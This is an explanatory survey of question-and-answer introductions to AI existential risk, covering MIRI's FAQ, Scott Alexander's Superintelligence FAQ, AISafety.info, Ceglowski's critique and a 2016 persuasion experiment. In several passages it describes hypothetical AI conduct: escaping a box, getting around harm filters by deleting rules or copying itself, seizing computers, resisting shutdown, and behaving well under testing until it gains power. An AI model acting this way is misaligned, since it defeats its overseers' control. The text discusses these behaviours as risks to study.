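# Question-and-answer explainers of AI risk, from the Superintelligence FAQ to AI Safety Info

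## What these explainers are and the argument they explain

Some researchers and writers think future AI systems could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. They worked out their reasons in academic papers and long forum debates, which newcomers seldom read, so since 2011 several of them have written question-and-answer explainers. The main ones include Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016); AI Safety Info, a site built from readers' questions, whose articles are signed AISafety.info; and the online answers accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

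A FAQ explainer introduces a subject through questions a reader might ask, each followed by an answer. An early example is the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. One of its questions is why people wouldn't simply keep a dangerous AI in a box, cut off from the internet. The answer gives three reasons in bullet points. The AI's makers will be tempted to let it out, because with internet access it could do more of whatever they want. It could also argue for its release more persuasively than anyone can imagine. And other labs would build more such machines within weeks or decades, so securing one would do little to remove the danger. Although fifteen questions come before this one, the only thing a reader needs from them is the meaning of "superintelligence".

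An essay primer is an introduction written as a continuous argument, meant to be read from start to end. For example, AISafety.info's *A case for AI safety* explains that an AI system has a goal when it keeps pushing toward one outcome across different situations, as a chess program does when it adapts to its opponent's moves. The next paragraph relies on that definition, and a reader who started there would wonder why it discusses chess. It explains that a chess program can only read the board and make legal moves, so it cannot look up its opponent's old games or stare them down. More capable systems with more access to the world can act more broadly and pursue more complicated goals.

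Some texts fall between a set of separate answers and a continuous argument. AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety* is the first in a series of short numbered articles that follow the order of an argument but can each be read alone. It also refers readers to a single narrative if they prefer that format.

These texts serve readers at different stages. Newcomers ask what superintelligence is. Doubters offer reasons not to worry, often worded as "Can't we just...?" People already persuaded want to know who is working on the problem and how to help. AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* lists purposes that match all three groups: a basic introduction, replies to objections, and a way into research or other useful projects. An earlier forum post about the same project, *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*, addresses a similar range of readers, from "skeptical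 newcomers" to convinced people who wonder where their skills would fit. Both posts describe intended readers, so they aren't evidence of who actually came.

### The chain of claims

Nearly all the explainers set out the same argument, which has five claims:

1. People can build AI with human-level abilities, and may do so soon.
2. AI may go on from there to superintelligence, meaning a mind much more intelligent than any human.
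3. Its goals may not be ours.
4. If it came into conflict with humanity, it could win.
5. The simple safeguards that occur to most people may fail.

A doubter who refutes any one of these has a reason to worry less, and most objections target just one. This helps explain why the argument divides so easily into questions.

The case for human-level AI starts by defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition MIRI borrowed from the AI researcher Shane Legg. Under this definition, a machine need not be conscious to be intelligent, which was MIRI's reply to philosophers such as John Searle, who denied that certain kinds of machine could have a mind. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose objected more directly that no computation can reproduce human thought. MIRI answered that an AI need not be a classical computer, which is a weaker reply because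 it doesn't address their point about computers. MIRI also described several routes to a general AI, including imitating the brain with neural networks and writing a small program that improves itself. If nobody ever found the principles of intelligence, engineers might still copy a human brain cell by cell and run the copy faster.

None of this shows that human-level AI is near, so the newer explainers rely on trends to make that case. AISafety.info's *The road from human level to superintelligent AI may be short* points to exponential growth in investment, hardware quality and software efficiency, and to the huge profits available to whoever builds a machine that can replace human workers.

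AISafety.info expects AI to pass the human level instead of stopping there. People have already built cranes and aircraft that outdo the human body, and the site sees no reason why general problem-solving should be different, since evolution cannot plan ahead and humans may simply be the first animals to have become generally intelligent. Its article *Human-level is not the limit* compares an advanced system to a hive of thousands or millions of supergeniuses who share what they know instantly, but adds that even this hive could not solve every problem.

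The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is called takeoff, and it can be slow, moderate or fast depending on how long it takes. In Alexander's illustration of a moderate takeoff, computers are still less intelligent than a smart adult in late 2065 and far beyond Einstein in 2066. A fast takeoff would take only days or weeks. One argument for a short takeoff is that human ability may cover only a small part of the range of possible intelligence, so a fast-improving machine would soon cross it. In chess and Go, programs went from matching the best players to far surpassing them within years. But these games have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself endlessly and get immediate feedback on whether it has improved, which it can't do in science or politics.

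AISafety.info puts the most weight on the argument from feedback. An AI that is good at AI research could write a better version of itself, which could then write a better one still. The loop could also run through the whole economy, with companies copying and speeding up their AI workers, earning more money and spending it on further improvements. The writers do not claim to know how long this would take, but they say that even the gradual scenarios under discussion last years rather than centuries.

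The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is the usual answer to the many readers who feel that such a clever mind would also be wise enough to treat people well. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, drew intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles on a graph, with a possible mind at nearly every point. One such mind is brilliant but wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed for a few exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay clever for long.

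Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. His orthogonality thesis could therefore be true even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to understand them.

The orthogonality thesis also establishes less than some readers think. AISafety.info's *What is the orthogonality thesis?* explains that the thesis alone shows that a superintelligence with the wrong goals is possible, not that one is likely. According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advocates often treat the possibility as a likelihood, and misleading language in the founding papers encourages them. Other critics reject the thesis itself. Some moral realists, who think there are objective moral truths, expect any sufficiently intelligent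 being to discover and follow them. Nora Belrose finds the thesis trivial, false or unintelligible, depending on how one reads it.

The reason the explainers give is that alignment is difficult. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, but AISafety.info's *AI's goals may not match ours* points out that people use the word in two different senses. For present-day systems, it usually means controlling visible behaviour, such as stopping a chatbot from advising a user on how to hide a corpse. For a machine smarter than its makers, it means getting the machine to value the right things deeply enough to stay safe when nobody can check its work.

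The same article gives three main difficulties. First, developers try to shape an AI's values through a training process that makes vast numbers of small automatic adjustments, and they do not learn from the resulting numbers what the system values. Second, they do not know exactly what to ask for. Someone could fill a page with the qualities of a good car, forget to mention noise, and get a car that matches the description but deafens its driver. Third, even with a perfect description of human values, training might produce a system that only pretends to hold them and takes care not to get caught. These are reasons to think alignment is hard and could go wrong, but they fall well short of proving that it will.

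One reader of that article wrote that an AI that took the teachings of Jesus to heart would share out the wealth of billionaires and dismantle every weapon, and so would be radically misaligned with humanity as it actually behaves. The objection is about whether anyone should want AI to be aligned with human goals, not about the chain of claims.

The explainers argue that even a machine with a seemingly harmless goal, such as counting grains of sand, could be dangerous because it would have instrumental goals. These are aims, such as survival and power, that help with almost any final goal. Bostrom reasoned that an agent can do more for its goal in the future if it still exists then, so it has reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value its own life. It also has reason to stop anyone from changing its goal. He thought this second motive might be more basic than the first for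 software that can copy itself.

AISafety.info's *Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us* explains the reasoning with a thought experiment about Peelie, a robot that cares only about peeling oranges. Peelie has reason to gather money for oranges and knives, and to persuade people never to turn it off. It also has reason to take over the building, in case someone there interferes, then the country, in case someone there wants the building back, and to hide all these plans. Peelie doesn't need to be conscious or hate anyone to do this. The article calls this an illustration, not a realistic scenario, because nobody is likely to build such a powerful machine and give it only one goal.

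A reader asked what would happen if Peelie also had a goal not to harm humans. The reply conceded that the threat would be much smaller if a typical superintelligence placed significant value on humans. The prediction of conflict therefore depends on how strong the case is that alignment may fail.

AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* argues that the outcome would depend on how powerful the AI was relative to humanity. An AI with the wrong goals might just obey if it were weak, bargain if it were about as powerful as humanity, and try to seize control if it were far more powerful. The article argues that humans dominate chimpanzees through intelligence and would defeat them even if every chimpanzee joined the fight. MIRI had already answered a related objection, that brains are no match for a gun or a rich opponent, by pointing out that intelligence produced both guns and money.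 The chimpanzee comparison makes it plausible that a big enough gap in intelligence would decide a conflict, but it doesn't show how big the gap must be.

MIRI also gave a two-part answer to readers who would add a safeguard by programming the machine not to harm anyone. If the safeguard is a filter that blocks harmful actions, the machine will treat it as an obstacle to its goal and look for a way around it, and human designers will then be trying to outwit something much smarter than they are. Making the avoidance of harm one of the machine's own goals removes that contest, but then somebody has to define harm. If harm means pain, the machine could rewire people so that they feel none. A list of forbidden acts would never be long enough, much like a cake recipe that only lists what to leave out.

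Engineers usually deal with such problems by trial and error. AISafety.info's *Why would misaligned AI pose a threat that we can't deal with?* argues that this may not be enough, because a fix that works on weaker systems may not work on stronger ones, and there might be no second attempt after the first serious failure. All these replies assume an AI far more capable than the people guarding it. A box or a filter looks much more useful against an AI of human ability, so the pessimism about safeguards depends heavily on the claim about superintelligence.

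### The Singularity FAQ of 2011

The question-and-answer format was used to explain advanced AI before it was used to warn about it. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, Gordon Worley answered questions about the Singularity, by which he meant a point where AI that designs ever faster computers makes technical progress practically instantaneous. The text is undated, but its nearest forecasts are for 2005 to 2010. Worley rated the current chance of disaster as high but still wanted the Singularity about as soon as was safely possible, and he included a question on how readers could join in. In 2011 the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, published a more sober FAQ by Luke Muehlhauser. Later explainers largely kept its order: what an intelligence explosion is, how likely it is, what would follow from it, and finally "Friendly AI", the institute's term for AI that stays safe and good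 for humanity after the explosion. The surviving version has 22 questions and 62 numbered references. On timing, Muehlhauser listed other people's forecasts without giving his own. They ranged from Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level machines by 2030 to a 2006 conference where 41% of participants said "never". In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, from December 2011, he said one attraction of short, well-referenced journal-style papers, a description that also fits the FAQ, was that the institute would spend less time answering the same questions.

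Muehlhauser announced the list on the forum LessWrong in *Singularity FAQ* (2011), where he wrote that he was sure it would "evolve over time". One commenter thought it still "a few inferential leaps" beyond many readers, who might not know that a copied brain could run far faster than a living one, so Muehlhauser added a parenthesis explaining that computer circuits communicate faster than neurons. Another noticed that the forecasts used "Singularity" for different events, and he fixed that too. In the draft, an AI told to minimise suffering "would" kill everyone, which became "might" in the surviving text. He was less willing to cut repetition. When a commenter complained that one phrase about humanity's complex wants came up about five times, he answered that not everybody reads a FAQ from start to finish. The same commenter had called "Nozick's experience machines" opaque, but the phrase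 is still there without an explanation.

Outside the forum, the blogger at Skeptical Science's *Singularity 101* found the ideas compelling but asked whether there was data behind them, and thought parts of the FAQ stretched science into science fiction. The post preserves the original first answer, which began by separating three meanings of "Singularity". The institute dropped "Singularity" from its name, as MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) records, and the list became the Intelligence Explosion FAQ, whose first answer gives only one meaning. According to a note at the foot of the page, the FAQ is up to date as of 2013, and MIRI and Muehlhauser may no longer hold the views in it.

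## Scott Alexander's Superintelligence FAQ (2016)

Five years after Muehlhauser's list, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote his own question-and-answer introduction to AI risk, the *Superintelligence FAQ*, which LessWrong dates to 20 September 2016. Two days later he announced a reader experiment on his blog, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), and one of the texts he tested was a draft of the FAQ. He described his explanations as "loosely adapted" from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and he built the closing answer around the title of the book's last section, "Philosophy With A Deadline".

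The FAQ has six main questions: what superintelligence is, whether it's too early to worry, why a fast takeoff might be dangerous, why a superintelligence would ever be hostile, whether there are easy fixes, and what people should do. Another seventeen questions branch off these, up to four levels deep. Question 2, for example, is whether it's too early to worry about machines that aren't yet as smart as rats. The answer mentions a "fast takeoff", so the follow-ups cover what that means (2.1), why anyone would expect one (2.1.2), and whether the reasoning is "just following an exponential trend line off a cliff" (2.1.2.1). A few follow-ups only cover definitions, but most raise the doubt the previous answer is likely to provoke. Readers without that doubt can skip to the next main question.

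### How fast AI might improve

Alexander explained slow takeoff with an invented IQ scale, warning that IQ doesn't actually work this way. A rat scores 10, a chimpanzee 30, the village idiot 60, an average human 100 and Einstein 200. If computers matched rats in 2020 and gained two points a year, people would have fifty years between the first computer of average human ability and the first to match Einstein, which is plenty of time to test the machines and build institutions around them.

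He then complained that this scale was "loading the dice". Evolution took about fifty million years and major redesigns of the brain to get from rat-like animals to chimpanzees, but only about five million years and minor changes to get from there to humans. The difference between an average person and Einstein needed no evolution. So he drew another scale, on which all humans sit close together. Computers still gain two points a year, but they go from average human to Einstein in one year and reach superintelligence five years after that.

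| Mind | Slow-takeoff score | Alexander's date | Date at two points a year | Evolutionary score | Alexander's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 2035 | 2030 | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 2045 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 2065 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 2115 | 100 | 2055 |
| As far beyond Einstein as he is beyond the village idiot | 340 | 2190 | 2185 | 110 | 2060 |

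On the slow-takeoff scale, Alexander's dates are five years too late, as if computers had started from zero in 2020 instead of from the rat's 10 points. The error is harmless because the gaps between human levels stay the same. More importantly, computers improve at the same steady pace on both scales, so the takeoff gets shorter only because Alexander moved the human scores closer together. He didn't measure the new spacing either. If points tracked evolutionary time, the step from chimpanzee to human would be 3 points, a tenth of the step from rat to chimpanzee, but he made it 38. Evolutionary time is also an uncertain guide to how long engineers will take.

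Alexander also had a real case, the history of computer Go, and added fifty years to its dates to get 2065 and 2066 for his moderate takeoff. In 1997 a program called Handtalk won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Because Go has fixed rules, this is only weak evidence about general intelligence.

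Alexander thought hardware might provide the further speedup needed for a fast takeoff, one that takes days or weeks. AlphaGo ran at about 0.5 petaflops, while China's TaihuLight, the fastest supercomputer of 2016, ran at almost 100. If someone moved a human-level AI from the slower hardware to the faster, it would think 200 times as fast, even if it became no smarter. If it had been making one revolutionary discovery every five years, like Einstein, it would now make one every nine days. Alexander wrote that a petaflop is a trillion operations per second, and a LessWrong reader pointed out that it is a quadrillion, but the correction doesn't change the ratio of 200.

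He also suggested that more computing power could make the AI smarter. As evidence, he argued that evolution had only "a few hundred thousand years" after the australopithecines, early relatives of humans, which was enough time to enlarge the brain but not to redesign it. But australopithecines lived millions of years ago, which weakens his point.

His last reason to expect a fast takeoff was self-improvement. In his example, an AI starts on 1 January, at first making forty breakthroughs in AI research per year, or one every nine days, and each breakthrough makes it 10% faster. The first three come on about 10, 18 and 25 January. By 20 March there is one a day, and late on the night of 29 March there is one every second.

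In this example each wait is 90% of the one before, starting with 9 days, then 8.1, then 7.29, and so on. An endless series like this has a finite sum, equal to its first term divided by one minus the ratio, which here is 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90 days. By about the end of March, the AI would have made infinitely many breakthroughs. It would reach a rate of one per second after about 130 breakthroughs, ten seconds before the 90 days are up.

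This growth is faster than exponential, although Alexander called it exponential. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at fixed intervals and never reaches infinity. In his example, the AI's speed doubles after 45 days, again after another 22.5, and again after another 11.25. If it had doubled every 45 days, it would have been only four times as fast at the end of March as on New Year's Day.

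Extrapolating curves of this kind has failed before. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to the world's population since the birth of Jesus. They jokingly predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then slowed.

The infinity in Alexander's example comes from assuming that every breakthrough brings the same 10% gain. If each gain were half the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the wait would shrink from nine days and level off at about 7.3, so the AI would go from forty breakthroughs a year to fifty. The outcome depends on whether the AI gets better at finding improvements faster than they become harder to find, and the example assumes that it does. This is the only slip in the arithmetic that affects the argument, because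 a reader who sees the word "exponential" may think that ordinary compound growth is enough to produce an explosion by spring. Alexander did say the process would stop at some physical limit, and he called the feedback loop "just one more possibility".

Alexander's case for worrying about speed doesn't depend entirely on self-improvement. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answered an AI researcher who doubted that machines could improve themselves explosively. It described self-improvement as only one input into the question of speed. Go programs had recently made very fast gains without redesigning themselves.

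To defend extrapolation in general, Alexander pointed to the world economy, which by his figures took a thousand years to double after AD 1, then five hundred, then three hundred, and now takes ten. He also pointed to the number of transistors on a chip, which he said doubles every eighteen months. Both sets of numbers are loose. An economy must grow by about 7% a year to double in ten years. At 3% it takes about 23 years, according to *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. Doubling every eighteen months from 500 transistors in 1965 would give about five trillion per chip by 2015. Alexander mentioned ten billion, which fits a doubling time of two years. Chips did improve enormously, though, and he concluded only that such trends sometimes hold even when they look absurd.

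The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Alexander took the comparison literally. He imagined a colony of 100 people that doubles every twenty years on a planet that can hold 10 billion. He calculated that if the colonists ignored overpopulation until Mars was 75% full, they would have waited 458 years and have six left. The correct figures are about 523 years and eight (his figures roughly fit a limit of 1 billion), but the error doesn't affect his point that exponential growth leaves little time at the end.

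### From lions to digits of pi

Speed matters only if a superintelligence would be dangerous, so Alexander next compared people with lions, which are stronger and faster but end up in zoos. The same argument has been made about chimpanzees, and Bostrom has made it about gorillas, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports. In a follow-up question, Alexander raised the objection that lions would tear apart a single human without tools. He replied that a lone superintelligence would be better off than that human because it could exploit all of human civilisation. His examples were Hitler, who took over much of a continent partly through oratory, and Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions from a design posted on an internet forum. Alexander treated both as minimum estimates of what a superintelligence could do. But they are rare successes among many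 ambitious people, so they show that such feats are possible, not that intelligence reliably produces them.

Like MIRI, Alexander thought that isolating the machine wouldn't help for long, since other teams would build their own. He added that people would want to use whatever an isolated machine produced. If it designed a cancer drug and doctors injected the drug into millions of patients, it could affect the world despite its isolation.

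Alexander next addressed why a superintelligence would want to hurt anyone. He imagined telling one to cure cancer. Nobody could list every step, since anyone who knew the steps could cure cancer without help. Its makers would have to give it the final goal and let it choose the means, perhaps by balancing how much cancer it removed, how quickly, and how likely the plan was to work. Launching every nuclear missile and killing everyone would score best on all three. The superintelligence might know that people would hate this plan and still carry it out, Alexander argued, just as people understand that evolution gave them a sex drive for reproduction and still use contraception.

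A harmless-sounding goal leads to the same result. Suppose someone tells a superintelligence to calculate as many digits of pi as it can in a year, and its own hardware can calculate a trillion. It could instead spend a month trying to seize the supercomputer TaihuLight, which is 200 times faster. If it succeeded, it could calculate about 183 trillion digits in the remaining eleven months (Alexander rounded this to 200 trillion). Even if failure meant being switched off with no digits, the attempt would produce more digits on average whenever its chance of success was better than about 1 in 183. It could calculate still more by controlling every computer in the world and putting people to work building more.

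By this reasoning, Alexander expected such a machine to resist being turned off, and he didn't trust tests on weaker systems. A human-level AI might have much less than a 1 in 183 chance of seizing a supercomputer, so it would do better to calculate quietly until people trusted it with more power. An AI might also behave well only because it had no better options. One of ordinary human ability that wanted to end cancer by any means would probably have to go into medical research. Testing behaviour alone couldn't distinguish either AI from one with good intentions. Alexander didn't discuss tests that look inside the system.

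Alexander then considered three instructions that might make a superintelligence safe. The first is a set of fixed rules, such as "cure cancer, but don't kill anybody". MIRI had already argued that a machine will treat such a rule as an obstacle, and Alexander described how it might get around one. The AI deletes the rule from its own program. If its makers forbid that, it builds a copy of itself without the rule. If they forbid that too, it releases a virus and reasons that the virus did the killing. A stricter rule against causing any death would also block a real cure, because if the cure saved a million people, at least one of them would go on to commit murder.

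The next proposal is to tell the AI to do what its programmer wants. The AI might find it easier to change what the programmer wants, by persuasion or brain surgery, than to cure cancer. The last proposal tries to prevent this by referring to what people want right now, with their brains unaltered. Alexander's answer to this one was "Maybe." He worried that the wording might hide a flaw too subtle for people to notice, and that nobody knew how to turn it into code. If it did work, it would give enormous power to whoever gave the orders.

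Alexander thought a good solution might be a superintelligence that understood human morality and believed in it, so that nobody would need to command it. Philosophers still disagree about what morality is, so he ended with research problems. These included how an AI could check that a rewritten version of itself would keep the same goals, and how to stop a learning system from seizing control of its own reward signal. The loopholes he described strongly suggest that a one-sentence instruction won't be enough, but they don't show that every safeguard would fail.

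### Objections from readers

In a comment on the *Superintelligence FAQ*, a LessWrong reader wrote that it "doesn't really touch the question of agency at all". An agent is a system that pursues goals by making and carrying out plans. The reader contrasted the FAQ with another introduction to AI safety, which argues that agency has to be developed through training and doesn't simply emerge from high intelligence. The criticism is mostly fair. The FAQ's pi example works only if the machine compares plans by how many digits they yield, and Alexander assumed this without arguing for it. His cancer example contains the start of an argument, though, since people who can't specify every step have a reason to build a system that chooses the steps itself. In a later reply to another critic, MIRI wrote that there are strong economic incentives to create autonomous agents. Companies have since built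 and sold such agents.

A commenter on Slate Star Codex objected to the idea of "giving" an AI a goal. In the machine learning of the time, the commenter wrote, instructing a system was closer to training a dog or cultivating a garden than to typing a command. This objection undermines Alexander's picture of a computer that follows its orders too literally. But it leaves another risk, because a trainer who can't state a goal directly can't be sure which goal the system has learned.

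One reader of the draft suggested reordering the AI's goals so that it would first avoid anything that more than a third of people would find morally distasteful, then maximise human happiness, and only then make paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal. The AI would then look for ways around its factory work rather than around human morality. Someone replied that a paperclip maker is far easier to program than a machine that can predict moral distaste. The machine might also gradually change people's tastes until fewer than a third minded heroin in the water. The suggestion removes the conflict between rule and goal that Alexander relied on, but the difficulty then lies in defining the first goal.

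Another commenter asked how an AI that ran a factory would learn to manipulate people, since nobody would need to teach it psychology. Someone replied that people would want a general AI because it could draw on many fields. The commenter answered that such an AI would surely have more than one goal. That may be true, but extra goals would make it safer only if some of them protected people.

A LessWrong reader objected to the missile example, arguing that if an AI can hack into a nuclear base and launch everything, a human can too, perhaps with an AI's help, and humans have a long history of killing each other. This is a good objection to the example, because Alexander chose a weapon that people already own. It doesn't apply to the lion comparison, which is about abilities that no human has. And if a human could use an AI to do the same damage, that would be a danger in addition to the one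 Alexander described. He also worried about what the head of Google might do with an obedient superintelligence.

Someone else asked for a seventh question: "Why do very smart people in high places say this is not a problem?" Alexander had quoted Ng's joke about Mars and listed famous people who were worried, but he did not explain why informed people disagree. His earlier Slate Star Codex post, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, came closer by collecting the views of leading researchers. Krakovna (2015) says in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* that Alexander included only full professors with many highly cited papers and well-respected scientists at big companies. Such a list shows that some experts are worried but doesn't explain why others aren't.

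A survey Alexander discussed on Slate Star Codex is more helpful. Many of the AI experts who answered accepted the basic argument, but 63% said that working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% said it was more valuable. They disagreed with him largely about timing. To answer them, he would have to rely on the takeoff argument, where his numbers are weakest.

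Experts also disagreed about how much weight to give their own forecasts. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni criticized Bostrom for relying mainly on surveys of researchers to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, then ran his own survey to refute him. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied that Bostrom's book owed its influence to its clear explanation of the danger, not to the forecasts. Alexander cited an average forecast of 2040, but only as a reason not to dismiss the subject. The disagreement continued, and Field (2025) made it the subject of a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

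### Ceglowski's talk

On 29 October 2016, less than six weeks after the FAQ appeared, the web developer Maciej Ceglowski gave a talk in Zagreb called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He published the text on his website, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it. He was criticizing Bostrom's book, but most of his objections apply equally to the FAQ.

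In the written version, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), he first set out six premises he thought the argument needed: thinking minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, minds far smarter than ours are possible, computers can still become much smaller and faster, an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, and it would want to improve itself. He then told a story about a robot that tells jokes. Its designers go home for the weekend, and it spends two days improving itself. On Monday it tells them a joke so funny that they die laughing, followed by the rest of humanity. He said he was telling the story to vaccinate his audience against the idea.

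Some of Cegłowski's objections were about how much power intelligence gives. He argued that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, couldn't talk an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that an AI on a server would have no body to move it with. He also pointed out that the Australian army once sent trucks with machine guns against emus and failed. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered point by point. It argued that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in the carrier, and that people are much easier to persuade with words than cats are. On the emus, it replied that people once fought rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control. But rats are still around, and the example is better evidence that technology increases human control over animals than that one clever mind would win quickly.

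Ceglowski also argued that intelligence belongs to whole civilisations. He said that Intel's best chip designers, left on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip. This is similar to Alexander's question about one human among lions, and MIRI gave a similar answer, that the AI would start with everything humanity knows. It could also run many copies of itself and pass each new skill to all of them.

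He doubted that a complex mind would have a goal as simple as making paperclips. The smartest person he had ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking and playing *World of Warcraft*, and he thought an AI might be just as unambitious. MIRI replied that a complicated organisation can pursue a simple goal, as companies do with profit. It found the roommate argument more promising, since an AI that pursued only limited tasks might be safe. But it added that somebody would have to work out how to build one, and that systems able to solve a wide range of problems were more profitable.

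Ceglowski's most important objection to the FAQ's self-improvement example was that he couldn't find the part of his brain that was good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat the procedure until he was the best neurosurgeon who ever lived. If an artificial mind were just as interconnected, it might have no single part that it could keep improving. MIRI replied that a program, unlike a brain, could find a faster way to do its arithmetic, install the change and restart. This makes repeated self-improvement plausible, but it doesn't show that the later gains would be as big as the earlier ones, as Alexander's 90-day calculation requires. MIRI acknowledged that it would be much more sympathetic to Ceglowski if it stopped believing that self-improvement could bring doublings in a time closer to weeks than to years.

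Ceglowski expected an AI to need a long childhood too, because it would have to learn from people at human speed. MIRI replied with a calculation. A doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, has about 100,000 consultations in twenty years. Britain's National Health Service sees that many people in 3.6 hours, so a system trained on one year of its records would have about 50,000 years of experience. This reasoning works for skills that people have already recorded, but not for ones that the AI could learn only by trying things and waiting for the results.

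He also said that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they had little hope of writing a moral code that would survive thousands of rounds of self-modification. MIRI agreed and took this as a reason not to try. It argued that the first advanced systems should instead have limited tasks and tolerate mistakes. This conflicts with the FAQ, which presented a superintelligence that shared human morality and needed no orders as the best hope.

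In the rest of the talk, Ceglowski argued from what he called the outside view. If people in robes come to the door with an excellent argument that a UFO is on its way, a sensible person takes the robes into account. He thought AI risk looked like a religion, with a god, an apocalypse and a constant need for money, and that it distracted the industry from surveillance and other harms that were already happening. He cited Alexander, who had written about reading one crackpot history after another and finding each of them convincing. MIRI replied that arguments like these work equally well against strange ideas that are true. Anyone who had judged the Wright brothers by the record of earlier people who thought they could fly would have been wrong about them.

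Ceglowski's opening story fits MIRI's reply better than it fits his own argument. In 1945 someone asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists at Los Alamos took this outlandish worry seriously, did the calculation, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Ceglowski said they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas he thought the study of the mind was about as advanced as seventeenth-century alchemy. If he was right about that, nobody in 2016 could do the equivalent calculation for AI, and his confidence that the danger was imaginary was no better founded than the alarm.

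## The 2016 experiment that tested the FAQ against essays

Alexander ran the experiment to find out, before promoting his FAQ, whether any existing introduction to AI risk was more persuasive. Each participant read one text and answered questions about it. Participants could stop partway, because Alexander thought holding a reader's attention was part of being persuasive. The invitation on Slate Star Codex especially welcomed people who knew nothing about AI risk or thought it was stupid.

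The last digit of each person's birth date determined which of five texts they read (Slate Star Codex, *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, 2016). People with a 0 or 1 read "The AI Revolution", from Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why, and those with a 2 or 3 read a draft of the FAQ. People with a 4 or 5 read Lyle Cantor's "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI", and those with a 6 or 7 read Michael Cohen's "Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence". The rest were a control group and read an essay unrelated to AI risk, by the physicist Sean Carroll, about whether we live in a simulation.

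Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written their text. About 70% said they had finished it, and another 22% said they had read at least half. His main measure, chosen beforehand, was overall concern about AI risk on a scale from 1 to 10. About half the participants answered both before and after reading. The others answered only afterwards, because people who remember their first answer may adjust the second to show a change. A month later he asked everyone again. By a commenter's count, 3,627 people took the first survey and 2,347 took the second.

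Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points. The AI texts did significantly better than the control but did not differ significantly from one another. Among the roughly 1,000 people who were only a little familiar with the subject, concern rose by 0.8 points, which Alexander didn't consider very different given the smaller sample. After a month, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

The FAQ's readers were somewhat underrepresented among people whose concern rose by three points or more. Cantor's essay lost more of its effect over the month than the others did, and some readers said Cohen's repelled them. Alexander therefore suggested sending people the Wait But Why essay instead of his own, though he admitted he might be overinterpreting noise.

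### Which steps people doubted

Participants also rated the likelihood of several steps in the argument, again from 1 to 10.

| Step | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| People invent human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 1 year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity | 6.4 | 6.8 |
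| A hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

People were most doubtful about human-level AI arriving this century and about a fast takeoff. Alexander found this encouraging because the argument doesn't strictly depend on either. The question about hostility also covered conflict with human interests, and participants had to assume that nobody made a particular effort to prevent it. Someone who trusted others to make that effort could give a high rating and still be unconcerned. Four participants gave the maximum rating for human-level AI, hostility and human defeat, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2.

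The ratings aren't probabilities either, because the ends of the scale were labelled "very unlikely" and "very likely". A commenter asked whether a 1 meant 8%, 1% or zero. A reader whose estimate of the chance of hostility rose from almost zero to 1% might have picked 1 both times.

The texts emphasised different steps, but Alexander found little evidence that any text was better than the others at persuading people of a particular step. He suggested that people who became more worried in general might have raised all their ratings together. Another commenter argued that the logic hardly mattered, and that reading anything about AI risk brought it to mind. The experiment can't rule this out, because the control essay didn't discuss the danger.

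### How much of the half point came from the texts

Alexander gave the 0.5 as the change for people overall, which suggests it includes the control group. If the control group's concern didn't change, the AI texts must have raised concern by about 0.6 points among their readers, because only about four-fifths of participants received them. If the control group's concern rose by 0.2, the AI texts added less than 0.4 to that.

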